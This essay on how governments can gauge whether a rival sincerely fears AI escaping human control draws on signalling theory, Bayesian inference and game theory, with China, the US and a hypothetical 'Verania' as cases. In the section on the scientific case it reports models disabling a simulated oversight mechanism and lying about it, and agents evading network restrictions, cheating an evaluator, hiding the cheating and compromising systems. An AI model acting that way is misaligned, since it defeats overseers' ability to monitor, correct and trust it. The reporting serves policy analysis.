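# Gauging whether a rival government sincerely believes AI could escape human control

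## What a government might believe about losing control of AI

When a government warns that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control, other governments have to decide whether it means what it says. This takes intelligence analysis and diplomacy as much as computer science. Outsiders can't observe a government's beliefs directly, so they infer them from speeches, budgets, laws, military journals, private conversations and sometimes stolen secrets. Western analysts have mostly asked the question about China. Chinese analysts have the same reason to ask it about the United States, and they can use the same methods.

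A government cares whether its rival sincerely believes AI could escape human control because restraint is easiest to sustain when both sides share that fear. If both believe that a certain kind of AI system could escape, each has its own reason not to build it, and an agreement between them needs little policing because cheating would endanger the cheater. If one side only professes the fear, the arrangement fails, because that side gains by continuing in secret while the other holds back. The sincere government may find out only after it has lost its lead. Dismissing a sincere warning as a ploy can do as much harm, because it forfeits an agreement that both sides would have kept.

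### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. This definition is close to the one in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, reserving the term for cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". A US bill introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much looser. It applies the term, among other things, to a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which could include a chatbot that a user has persuaded to break its rules.

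Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, collected the senators' wording along with many others and found no consensus on what loss of control means. They propose a scale that runs from "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain) through "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable with difficulty) to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. So two governments can both say they fear loss of control when one means a misbehaving chatbot and the other means human extinction.

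In misuse, by contrast, a person directs the harm, for example by using an AI system to break into a bank's computers or design a pathogen. The system does what that person wants. Bengio and colleagues class malicious use separately from loss of control, which they put among malfunctions, though they allow for a case in between, where someone deliberately instructs a system to undermine human control. Nearly every state has reason to fear hackers or terrorists with AI, whether or not it believes AI could escape human control, so a government's warning about misuse is weak evidence that it holds that belief.

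Accidents in narrow systems are also different from loss of control. A radar classifier that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile has failed, perhaps disastrously, but it doesn't resist being switched off. The UN panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguished the two by what happens as a system becomes more capable. Ordinary errors often diminish as a system improves, but when a system's actions work together towards a goal its users never intended, the problem can get worse as the system gets better at planning. Stix and colleagues found American defence documents that use "loss of control" in yet another sense, to mean that an adversary has gained control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon.

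In the Chinese case, the most important distinction is between fear that AI could escape human control and the state's fear of losing control over information. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces Chinese AI policy since 2017 to the competing aims of control and growth. Control in that sense is the state's control over companies and citizens. A chatbot that tells users what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 is out of control from a censor's point of view, even though the company that runs it can switch it off within a minute. From abroad, rules against such a chatbot may look much like rules against runaway AI, because tests before release and a power to suspend the service would serve either purpose.

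The same commentary can be read as evidence of fear that AI will escape human control or of fear of social unrest. China Daily reported one such commentary by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, on the website of China's internet regulator. Wang wrote that the country's AI governance framework aims to keep technology under human control, and listed national security, social stability and long-term survival among the things it protects.

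### Anquan and shikong

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) makes the sorting harder because it covers both "safety" and "security", and a translator into English has to pick one. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a Chinese standard, uses "security" in its own English title. According to a translator's note, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the same word as "safety" in most places. A reader who sees "AI safety" in such a text may assume it means what AI researchers in California mean by it, when the Chinese text may be referring to data leaks or forbidden content.

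Specialists disagree about how far the meaning of *anquan* has changed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that the ambiguous Chinese term has begun to include international worries about existential risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution, and treats a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024 as an example of "imagined convergence". Both positions may be right. Such a broad word can cover a new worry as well as the old ones, so its appearance in a document is weak evidence of which worry is meant.

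*Shikong* (失控), "out of control" or "loss of control", looks more promising because it seems to name the danger, but it is an everyday word that Chinese speakers also use for skidding cars and lost tempers. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. The glossary gives it two senses. The first is that something stops working according to set rules or human wishes, and the second is that people lose control of it. A faulty delivery robot that people can still switch off is *shikong* in the first sense. Only the second sense comes close to loss of control as defined for AI.

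An analyst can infer only part of what Xi Jinping meant from the wording of his 2026 call to "forestall loss of control." In the English text in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, Xi mentions "abuses and malicious use" separately, which suggests he meant something other than misuse. The wording does not show whether he was thinking of systems that malfunction or systems that nobody can stop.

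### How strong the scientific case is

A government that doubts AI could escape human control may be sincere, because some scientists doubt it too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the risk as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Loss of control would require AI systems that are capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) still consistently failed at longer tasks, and Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Some of the experts they cite consider human extinction plausible, while others expect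 that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and the United States is not listed among the countries that did. Neither fact is much evidence of what either government believes, since the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy.

Events in the summer of 2026 challenged the February judgement. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions between May and July, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs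 the panel and also chaired the February report, said that the three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. People stopped the agents, so the episode was not a full loss of control, and the panel did not estimate how likely or how near a severe case might be.

A sceptic can also point to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of published experiments. It covers eight properties that theorists regard as contributing to loss of control, and grades 19 studies on whether they measured the property they claimed to measure, covered the whole of it, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. The review rates six of the properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, as "weakly plausible". It rates autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself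 and keep the copies running, as "speculative" because the only two studies of it contradict each other. It rates situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, as "weakly implausible".

Those labels are ratings of the quality of the evidence, not odds. The models in the studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests for the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger is real.

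The two reviews disagree about whether AI models have situational awareness. Bengio and colleagues write that leading models are starting to show instances of it reliably. Uuk and colleagues give their highest rating to a study in which models failed tests of it, and they suspect that a model which recognises a public test may have memorised it. They concede that more generous scoring could reverse their verdict. Two advisers in Beijing or Washington who had each read a different review would sincerely give a minister different briefings.

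### Four claims inside one belief

To say that a government "sincerely believes AI could escape human control" is to run together at least four claims that it might make:

1. Loss of control could happen.
2. It could happen soon.
3. Our own systems could cause it.
4. We would pay to prevent it.

The last describes priorities more than a belief, but it is the one a rival seeking mutual restraint most needs to know about.

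In a hypothetical country, Verania, scientific advisers have persuaded the cabinet that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape control. The cabinet thinks such a system is forty years away. It expects the trouble to start in careless private laboratories abroad, because the state supervises every large computing centre at home. It would not delay any project because of the risk. Verania's foreign minister can sincerely tell a summit that AI may one day escape human control. If a rival cut back its own programme because the speech led it to expect Verania to do the same, it would be making a bad mistake, even though nobody had deceived it.

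A government may also be more or less confident of each claim, and modest doubts compound when the claims are combined. Suppose a less relaxed Veranian cabinet is 90 per cent sure that loss of control is possible. If it is possible, the cabinet sees a 10 per cent chance of its happening within ten years, and if it does happen, a 10 per cent chance that a Veranian system is the cause. The cabinet's probability that a Veranian system will cause a loss of control within ten years is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9 per cent. Whether that justifies an expensive restriction at home depends on how much the restriction would lower the figure and on what the cabinet means by "loss of control", which is a vague term. Sincere ministers who have extinction in mind might spend heavily to prevent it, while equally sincere ministers who picture a week of power cuts probably would not.

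Some other combinations of beliefs lead to conduct that is easier to misread. A government may believe that its own laboratories could soon lose control of AI, but race ahead because it fears a rival's lead more. It looks hypocritical from outside, but it might stop if the rival did. A government that believes only foreign systems are dangerous will sincerely push for international rules but see little reason to apply them at home. A government may also pay for controls without holding any of these beliefs, for example when it has chatbots tested before release for censorship purposes.

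No single piece of evidence can settle the whole question. A speech about the future of humanity bears mainly on whether a government thinks loss of control is possible. Emergency plans with near dates bear on how soon it expects the danger, and rules for domestic developers bear on whether it distrusts its own systems. Only the money it spends and the capabilities it forgoes could show whether it is willing to make sacrifices to reduce the danger. A government's stated concern is what it says about the danger in any forum, and its revealed concern is what its spending, rules and conduct suggest it believes. Verania has shown plenty of stated concern but almost no revealed concern.

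### The institutions

"China" and "the United States" each refer to many offices, which may disagree. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body, but describes its risk framework as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understand the danger. The framework may not reflect the Politburo's views. The bodies below appear most often in the evidence.

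| Body | Country | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo | China | Leading body of the Communist Party, under Xi Jinping |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | China | Main regulator of AI services |
| TC260 | China | National cybersecurity standards committee, author of the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| CAICT | China | Think tank and testing body under the industry ministry |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | China | Counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes |
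| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China | Voice of the government at the UN and in talks with other states |
| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | China | Armed forces of the Communist Party |
| White House | United States | Source of executive orders and national AI strategy |
| Congress | United States | Author of federal laws and budgets |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | United States | Commerce Department centre for testing AI models, known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute |
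| State Department | United States | Diplomatic service |
| Department of Defense | United States | Armed forces; also uses the name Department of War since September 2025 |
| Intelligence community | United States | The CIA and other agencies that assess foreign governments |

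## Signals, indices and what makes evidence of belief hard to fake

A government may claim to believe that AI could escape human control when it doesn't, or believe it without saying so. Observers therefore need evidence that sincere governments produce more often than insincere ones. Political scientists have studied a similar problem for decades, usually to find out whether a state would really fight over territory or really wanted peace. They were studying intentions rather than beliefs about a technology, but their reasoning still applies because a government that knows it is being watched can disguise both.

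### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning comes from a "tacit or explicit understanding among the actors". Diplomatic protests are signals, and so is the phrase "loss of control" in a speech. A liar can use such words as easily as an honest speaker. An index is a statement or action that carries some evidence of its own, because observers believe that it is "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote both definitions in the memorial roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

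Whether something counts as an index depends on what observers believe, and they can be wrong. Suppose an American analyst treats the number of Chinese papers on AI *anquan* as an index of Chinese fear of runaway AI. If most of those papers are about data leaks, the count doesn't measure that fear, and the analyst is misled even though nobody has lied.

Jervis also warned that an index loses value once the observed party learns that others are reading it. *Robert Jervis*, Snyder's 2000 profile, lists the manipulation of indices among the subjects that Jervis examined. For example, a rival of Verania, a hypothetical country, might count the Veranian engineers who work on shutting down runaway AI systems. The count is a good index as long as the Veranians don't know about it. Once a Veranian official reads about it in a foreign think tank's report, the national laboratory can raise the count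 by giving two hundred existing engineers a new job title. Publishing a list of the best indicators of Chinese sincerity would likewise reveal them to Beijing.

According to Snyder, scholars now commonly call Jervis's two categories, signals and indices, "cheap talk" and "costly signals". Cheap talk carries no direct penalty for its sender, whether it is true or false, and a costly signal is an act that would be too burdensome for a government without the professed belief to imitate. These terms match Jervis's only roughly, because some indices place no burden on the government. For example, a minister's remark to a colleague over lunch is good evidence only because the minister did not expect foreigners to hear it.

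### Sinking costs and tying hands

A government can make its signals more believable by making them costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Leaders can sink costs by spending resources at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty if they fail to follow through, typically because voters would punish them for breaking a public commitment. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was looking in the 1950s for ways to make American security commitments believable.

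In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Separating these differences gives two more mechanisms. "Installment costs" fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. "Reducible costs" are incurred at the outset, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word.

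All four mechanisms have possible counterparts in AI policy. A government that dismantles a finished computing centre incurs a sunk cost. One that sets up a permanent AI inspectorate takes on installment costs, though a later budget may cancel them. A government would face a reducible cost if it placed a deposit with a foreign bank and got it back only by staying below an agreed limit on training. A public promise to suspend a dangerous project ties the government's hands if people at home would punish it for breaking the promise. Most real signals combine several mechanisms, as Quek says of troop mobilisations.

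Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found each kind of signal. For three of the mechanisms, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one, and only a high cost improved credibility. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. These results concern what people believe, which may differ from what is true. LEVYNA, a Czech research group, tested whether signals actually identify cooperative people in three studies with more than 2,200 participants. Under time pressure, high-cost signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly, but they did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had time to think, cooperators more often chose low-cost signals, and these predicted cooperation more reliably. The findings may not apply to governments, but they are a reason not to treat a signal's high cost as proof of sincerity.

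### Why honest reassurance is expensive

Much of this theory grew out of the study of threats, where a state wants to prove its resolve, meaning its willingness to fight. A government that says it fears runaway AI, and would hold back if others did, is attempting something closer to reassurance, which means convincing a rival that their goals are compatible. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder. A signal is credible when sending it would leave a dishonest state worse off, and the ideal signal would leave an honest state no worse off. States can often find a signal close to that ideal when they want to show resolve, but usually not when they want to reassure.

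A leader who sincerely vows in public to defend an island never faces the consequences of backing down. Sending troops there costs money, but the troops also help to win the battle if it comes, a benefit that a bluffer who doesn't intend to fight won't get.

Reassurance usually requires a state to make itself weaker. If it scraps weapons or gives up territory it could have taken, it becomes more exposed to both the rival and third countries, which is a loss even for a state with no hostile plans. Tying hands also works less well, because voters who distrust the rival are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to it. Yoder cites experiments in which breaking an assurance brought a smaller domestic penalty than abandoning a threat, or none at all.

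Suppose that Verania wants to prove its fear of runaway AI by not training its strongest models for a year. Even if the fear is real, Verania falls behind its rival and any third country that keeps training. If it wanted to prove its determination to lead in AI instead, it could build an enormous computing centre, which it would still have afterwards.

Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that reassurance can still succeed, but only when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The paper's historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

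To illustrate Kydd's condition with invented numbers, suppose an agreement to limit dangerous AI is worth 10 units to a sincere Verania, which wants the danger reduced, and 5 to an insincere one, which wants only the prestige. If securing the agreement required a signal that meant giving up 7 units, only a sincere Verania would send it. Both would send it if it meant giving up 3, and neither would if it meant giving up 12. But an insincere Verania that expected to cheat undetected while its rival held back might value the agreement at 12, and it would then send any signal that a sincere Verania would. Inspections would help by reducing what an insincere Verania could gain from cheating, which lowers the agreement's value to it.

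Scholars disagree about how often states can find signals that are credible without being too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a split between offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, and scholars who think well-meaning states can always find such signals. Yoder's later work falls between the two, arguing that credible reassurance is possible but often too great a sacrifice for states that would otherwise offer it. On that view, many governments that sincerely fear losing control of AI will never do anything dramatic to prove it.

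How much a country gives up by sending a signal also depends on its position. Yoder notes that a rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do when it is strong. A country that lags in frontier AI gives up nothing today by promising not to train systems that it can't yet build. The same promise from the leading country would be better evidence. Yoder discusses one remedy, in which the stronger state keeps up limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that the rising state gains less by feigning friendliness. Washington could apply this to AI by announcing that nothing Beijing said about AI risk would affect American controls on chip exports, which would give Beijing one less reason to say something it didn't believe.

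### When talk is cheap but informative

Cheap talk can still carry information if lying would provoke a reaction the liar doesn't want. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) begins with an exchange from 1876, in which Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was cheap talk, and no German voter heard it, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

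Trager's explanation is that both governments knew the reply might drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's great enemy. Germany would not have run that risk if it had cared little about Austria. Trager also gives the analogy of a job applicant who could become either a highly paid pilot or a poorly paid flight steward. The applicant has a good reason not to invent flying experience, because a novice hired as a pilot may crash the plane. In both cases the two sides share some interests. Cheap talk conveys no information when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

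By this standard, a speech about AI and the future of humanity is poor evidence because it provokes nobody. Verania would give better evidence by privately admitting to its rival that a Veranian laboratory had briefly lost control of an AI agent. The rival might then demand inspections or leak the story to the press, and an insincere Verania would have little reason to risk either unless it hoped to frighten the rival into slowing down.

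A government can also reveal what it cares about by giving up something else. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites a proof that cheap talk about several issues can convey information where talk about one issue could not. In Trager's two-issue model, as Yoder summarises it, a state that says one issue matters more gives up its chance of getting its way on the other, which gives its claim some credibility. If Verania told its rival that it would stop contesting export controls in return for limits on autonomous AI, the rival would learn more than from a list of demands all described as urgent. Yoder cautions that states haggling over a known dispute want the other side to know their priorities, whereas a state trying to look harmless may want to hide them.

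### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

For the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose account appears in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, a signal carries information about the world when it changes the probabilities of what the world is like. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds are the probability that the government is sincere divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the government is sincere divided by its probability if the government is not.

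Suppose an analyst starts with a 40 per cent probability that Verania is sincere. The odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. The analyst thinks 90 per cent of sincere governments and 75 per cent of insincere ones would give a speech about loss of control. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2, so a speech raises the odds to 0.8, which is a probability of about 44 per cent. The table gives the result for the speech and for a costly act, each starting from 40 per cent. All the numbers are invented.

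| Evidence | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | New probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 44% |
| No speech | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 21% |
| Costly act | 20% | 2% | 10 | 87% |
| No costly act | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 35% |

The costly act is strong evidence of sincerity because hardly any insincere government would perform it. Four out of five sincere governments wouldn't perform it either, so its absence is only weak evidence of insincerity. The speech proves little, because insincere governments would often give it too, but silence is a fairly good reason for doubt when nearly every sincere government would speak.

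The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that only 2 per cent of insincere governments would perform the costly act. If 10 per cent would, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2 and the new probability is only 57 per cent. Jervis warned that more insincere governments will perform such an act once they learn that observers are looking for it. If 20 per cent did, the same share as among sincere governments, the act would not help an observer distinguish between the two.

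The same act can also have a different likelihood ratio for each of the four claims that make up a sincere belief that AI could escape human control.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Under Bayes' rule, an analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the government is sincere. Ten independent speeches with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise the probability of sincerity from 40 to about 80 per cent. But if ten Veranian officials read out the same approved paragraph, the last nine add almost nothing, and the probability should stay near the 44 per cent it reached after the first.

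The analyst should ask how probable each new item was, given what had already happened. Once a head of government has spoken about loss of control, ministries may repeat the phrase 95 per cent of the time whether or not anyone believes it, so the likelihood ratio for the repetition is 1. Likewise, China Daily's report on Wang Yingchun's commentary adds no evidence beyond the commentary itself, and MIRI's compilation of Chinese statements adds none beyond the statements it contains.

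Missing evidence can mislead in the same way. An analyst who listed five costly acts that Verania had not performed, and multiplied by 0.82 for each, would end at about 19 per cent. But if the finance ministry had blocked all five to save money, the five together should count for little more than one.

### Four criteria for an indicator

A good indicator of sincerity is much more likely to appear if a government is sincere than if it is not (a likelihood ratio well above 1), and will remain so. The theory implies four criteria: producing the indicator would hurt an insincere government more than a sincere one, sincere belief is the only good explanation for it, outsiders can see it, and nobody staged it for them.

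To meet the cost criterion, an act must be more worthwhile for a sincere government than for an insincere one. If the act is equally burdensome for both and brings both the same benefit, both will perform it or neither will, however great the burden. When the burden is equal, the sincere government must gain something the insincere one doesn't value, such as a lower chance that an AI system escapes.

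Other explanations matter because each one raises the probability that an insincere government would do the same thing. Yoder's example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which might be about natural resources, regional military power, maritime commerce or national identity. An American observer would worry far more about some of these motives than others, but the same actions fit all of them. Tests of chatbots before release are similarly ambiguous because they can serve censorship as well as safety. Wikisum's *Hypotheses on misperception*, a set of notes on a 1968 article by Jervis, points out that people forget a single piece of evidence may support opposing views.

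Outsiders must also be able to see the act. A secret order to halt a dangerous experiment might be excellent evidence of fear, but it can't change the mind of a rival who never hears of it. If the government announces the order without proof, the rival again has only a statement to judge.

Visibility conflicts with the last criterion, because a government would choose to stage the things that foreigners can easily see. The most useful evidence is often something that officials produced for their own purposes but outsiders can inspect, such as a procurement notice for emergency shutdown equipment. Staged acts can also be informative. The signals in Kydd's theory are deliberately performed for a foreign audience, and they work because an insincere government would not make the sacrifice they require. An act that requires little sacrifice is strong evidence only if it was not staged.

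Few real indicators will meet all four criteria. If Verania stopped a half-finished training run for its best model, the halt would be expensive, and foreigners might be able to confirm it from the computing centre's electricity use. But Verania might have stopped because it ran short of chips or because the model was disappointing. An internal memorandum ordering the halt on safety grounds would make those explanations less likely, provided Verania had not written it for foreigners to find.

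### Why a frightened government may still race

A government's conduct is the least reliable guide to its beliefs when it is racing to develop AI. How fast it moves depends on what it expects its rival to do as well as on what it fears, so a government that speeds up may still sincerely fear losing control of AI.

Political scientists compare two sets of preferences. In a prisoners' dilemma, each side would rather exploit the other's restraint than share in it. In a stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best but does badly if it holds back alone. Jervis used both games in a 1978 article which, as Snyder recounts, showed how fear can drive states that are content with the status quo into an arms race. The table assigns invented values to the outcomes for a sincere Verania, which has stag-hunt preferences, and an insincere one, which has prisoners' dilemma preferences.

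| Outcome | Value to a sincere Verania | Value to an insincere Verania |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 10 | 7 |
| Verania races alone | 7 | 10 |
| Both countries race | 4 | 4 |
| Verania holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

An insincere Verania races whatever its rival does. A sincere Verania does worst if it holds back alone, because the rival may still build a system that escapes, and if the system doesn't escape, the rival will have a commanding lead. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* to a sincere Verania, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A Verania that sincerely fears runaway AI will therefore still race if it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will hold back.

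Racing to build AI is limited evidence of insincerity, because a government that sincerely fears losing control may race too. If every insincere government would race and 70 per cent of sincere ones would too, the likelihood ratio is 0.7, and an observer who began with a 40 per cent probability that the rival is sincere should lower it to about 32 per cent. The observer's own conduct may also be part of why the rival is racing. Snyder reports Jervis's finding that leaders tend to underestimate how far an adversary's actions are a reaction to their own. Restraint can also mislead, because a government with no fear of AI may go slowly for lack of money or chips.

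A government may race to build AI even though it fears losing control of it. An analyst can distinguish it from an unconcerned government by looking at precautions that don't depend on what the rival does. A government that races out of fear still has reason to limit its AI agents' access to outside networks and to rehearse shutting them down. Neglecting precautions that wouldn't slow it down hurts the credibility of its stated fear more than racing does. An offer to stop if the rival stops is weak evidence on its own, because an insincere government could easily make it. A government that meant to cheat would have more to lose by offering to let the rival's inspectors into its laboratories.

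The rival can also slow down a little and watch the response. In the example, a slowdown might raise a sincere Verania's estimate of *p* above 57 per cent and lead it to prefer holding back, whereas an insincere Verania would keep going. Verania's response would be better evidence than anything it did while both countries were racing, as long as it could see the slowdown and did not take it for a trick.

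## Why a government might feign, inflate or hide its concern

A government that warns about runaway AI usually has other aims too. Analysts who know these aims can estimate how likely the government would be to give the same warning if it didn't believe it, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. They can also look for the pattern each motive would produce in what the government says, when and to whom.

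### Reasons to feign or inflate concern

The simplest motive is to slow down a rival that is ahead. If the hypothetical Verania can't match its rival's models, it gains from a pause whether or not it thinks the models are dangerous. An insincere Verania would probably propose limits just above its own level, so that they restrict only the rival, and lose interest once it caught up, while a sincere Verania would still want limits after taking the lead.

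A leading power can use the same fear to stop others from catching up, and some of the Chinese press reads American warnings this way. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a 2026 memo in which Anthropic, an American AI company, supported tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will release products sooner and test them less. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to combine safety talks with controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". Anthropic and McGuire may both be sincere, but an observer in Beijing can't easily tell their concern for safety from a wish to stay ahead.

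The motive that Western analysts most often suspect in Beijing is relief from those export controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes a possible "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease controls on advanced AI chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Such a deal would in effect reward Beijing for professing concern. Singer wants Washington to reject the deal, as it did in 2024, when the Chinese delegation to talks in Geneva was intent on getting the controls lifted. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks Washington should consider it, because he sees the controls as an act of aggression that did not stop China from building powerful AI.

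If Beijing voiced concern about AI safety only to get chips, its negotiators would raise export controls whenever safety came up, and they would voice less concern once China could get the chips another way. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping fits the first prediction, since its discussion of AI begins with chip controls.

The second prediction has been partly tested, because Washington began allowing sales of some of the chips for a fee. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) said turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". In January 2026 his administration approved exports of the more powerful H200 chip, with a 25 per cent fee, a cap on volume and a ban on military use, according to Newser's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell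 Advanced AI Chips to China*. Chinese concern did not obviously fade. Four months later Singer wrote that China was investing more in safety, and that the Shanghai AI Lab had tested models for extreme risks, with results similar to Anthropic's. But Washington still withheld its most advanced chips, so Beijing still had a reason to feign concern.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes keeping discussions of AI risk separate from any talks on export controls. Technical experts would exchange information about risk without trading concessions, and the separation would weaken this motive.

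Expressing concern about AI can also improve a government's standing with third countries. A government with this motive would raise the issue most at the United Nations, blame its rival for the danger, and have little to contribute when engineers met in private.

A government might also use safety exchanges to learn about its rival's models. Singer recommends that the two countries discuss how to test for extreme risks, but withhold the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into models and the ways they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. A government that mainly wanted information would press for those details and offer few of its own.

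Finally, a government can use the fear of runaway AI to justify control at home. Beijing could cite it when tightening censorship, and Washington could cite it when taking charge of private laboratories or making their research secret. An observer should check whether the new powers would help anyone stop an AI system.

### Reasons to hide real concern

A government that fears AI may hide its concern to avoid constraints on developing it. Once it admits that its own laboratories could lose control of AI, its citizens and allies will ask why it lets the work continue. It would probably study the danger in secret while insisting in public that the evidence was too weak to act on.

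Other governments may want to hide technical weakness. If a Veranian AI agent escaped from a test, reporting it would reveal that Verania's engineers couldn't contain their own system. Outsiders would usually hear about such incidents from leaks or foreign victims.

Expressing fear can also discourage investment. A government that has asked investors and ministries to commit to AI for a decade won't want to tell them that the technology may be uncontrollable. It would sound confident at home even if its officials were privately anxious.

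Finally, a government known to be afraid has less bargaining power. If Verania's rival learns that Verania would give almost anything for a joint pause, it can demand trade concessions in return. Verania would do better to seem relaxed and let retired officials ask quietly whether a pause is possible.

Soviet leaders hid their fear of nuclear war in a similar way. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews that an American defence contractor conducted as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Official ideology held that the country could survive a nuclear war, but according to the interviews nobody in the leadership believed it. In a 1972 exercise, officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev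 "trembled" when asked to push a button, and that he checked with the defence minister that it was only an exercise. Such memories may be selective, but they contradict the American historian Richard Pipes, who argued in the late 1970s that the Soviets did not regard nuclear war as mutual suicide.

### How the motives differ for laggards and leaders

| Motive | Lagging power | Leading power |
|---|---|---|
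| Slow a rival | Strong, since a pause stops the gap from growing | Strong, but the aim is to stop others from catching up |
| Win relief from export controls | Strong if it depends on foreign chips | Weak for chips, though it may want other goods that the rival controls |
| Gain standing with third countries | Strong, and promises cost it little | Moderate, since it may want to calm fears of its dominance |
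| Learn about a rival's models | Strong | Weaker, since it mainly learns how close the rival is |
| Justify control at home | Depends on domestic politics | Depends on domestic politics |
| Avoid constraints | Weak until its own models become dangerous | Strong, since limits would affect it first |
| Conceal technical weakness | Strong, since an accident may show how far behind it is | Strong, since an accident may damage its sales and prestige |
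| Keep investors and ministries committed | Strong, since catching up is expensive | Strong, since staying ahead is expensive |
| Deny a rival bargaining power | Strong if it needs the leader to stop | Moderate, since it can offer to slow down |

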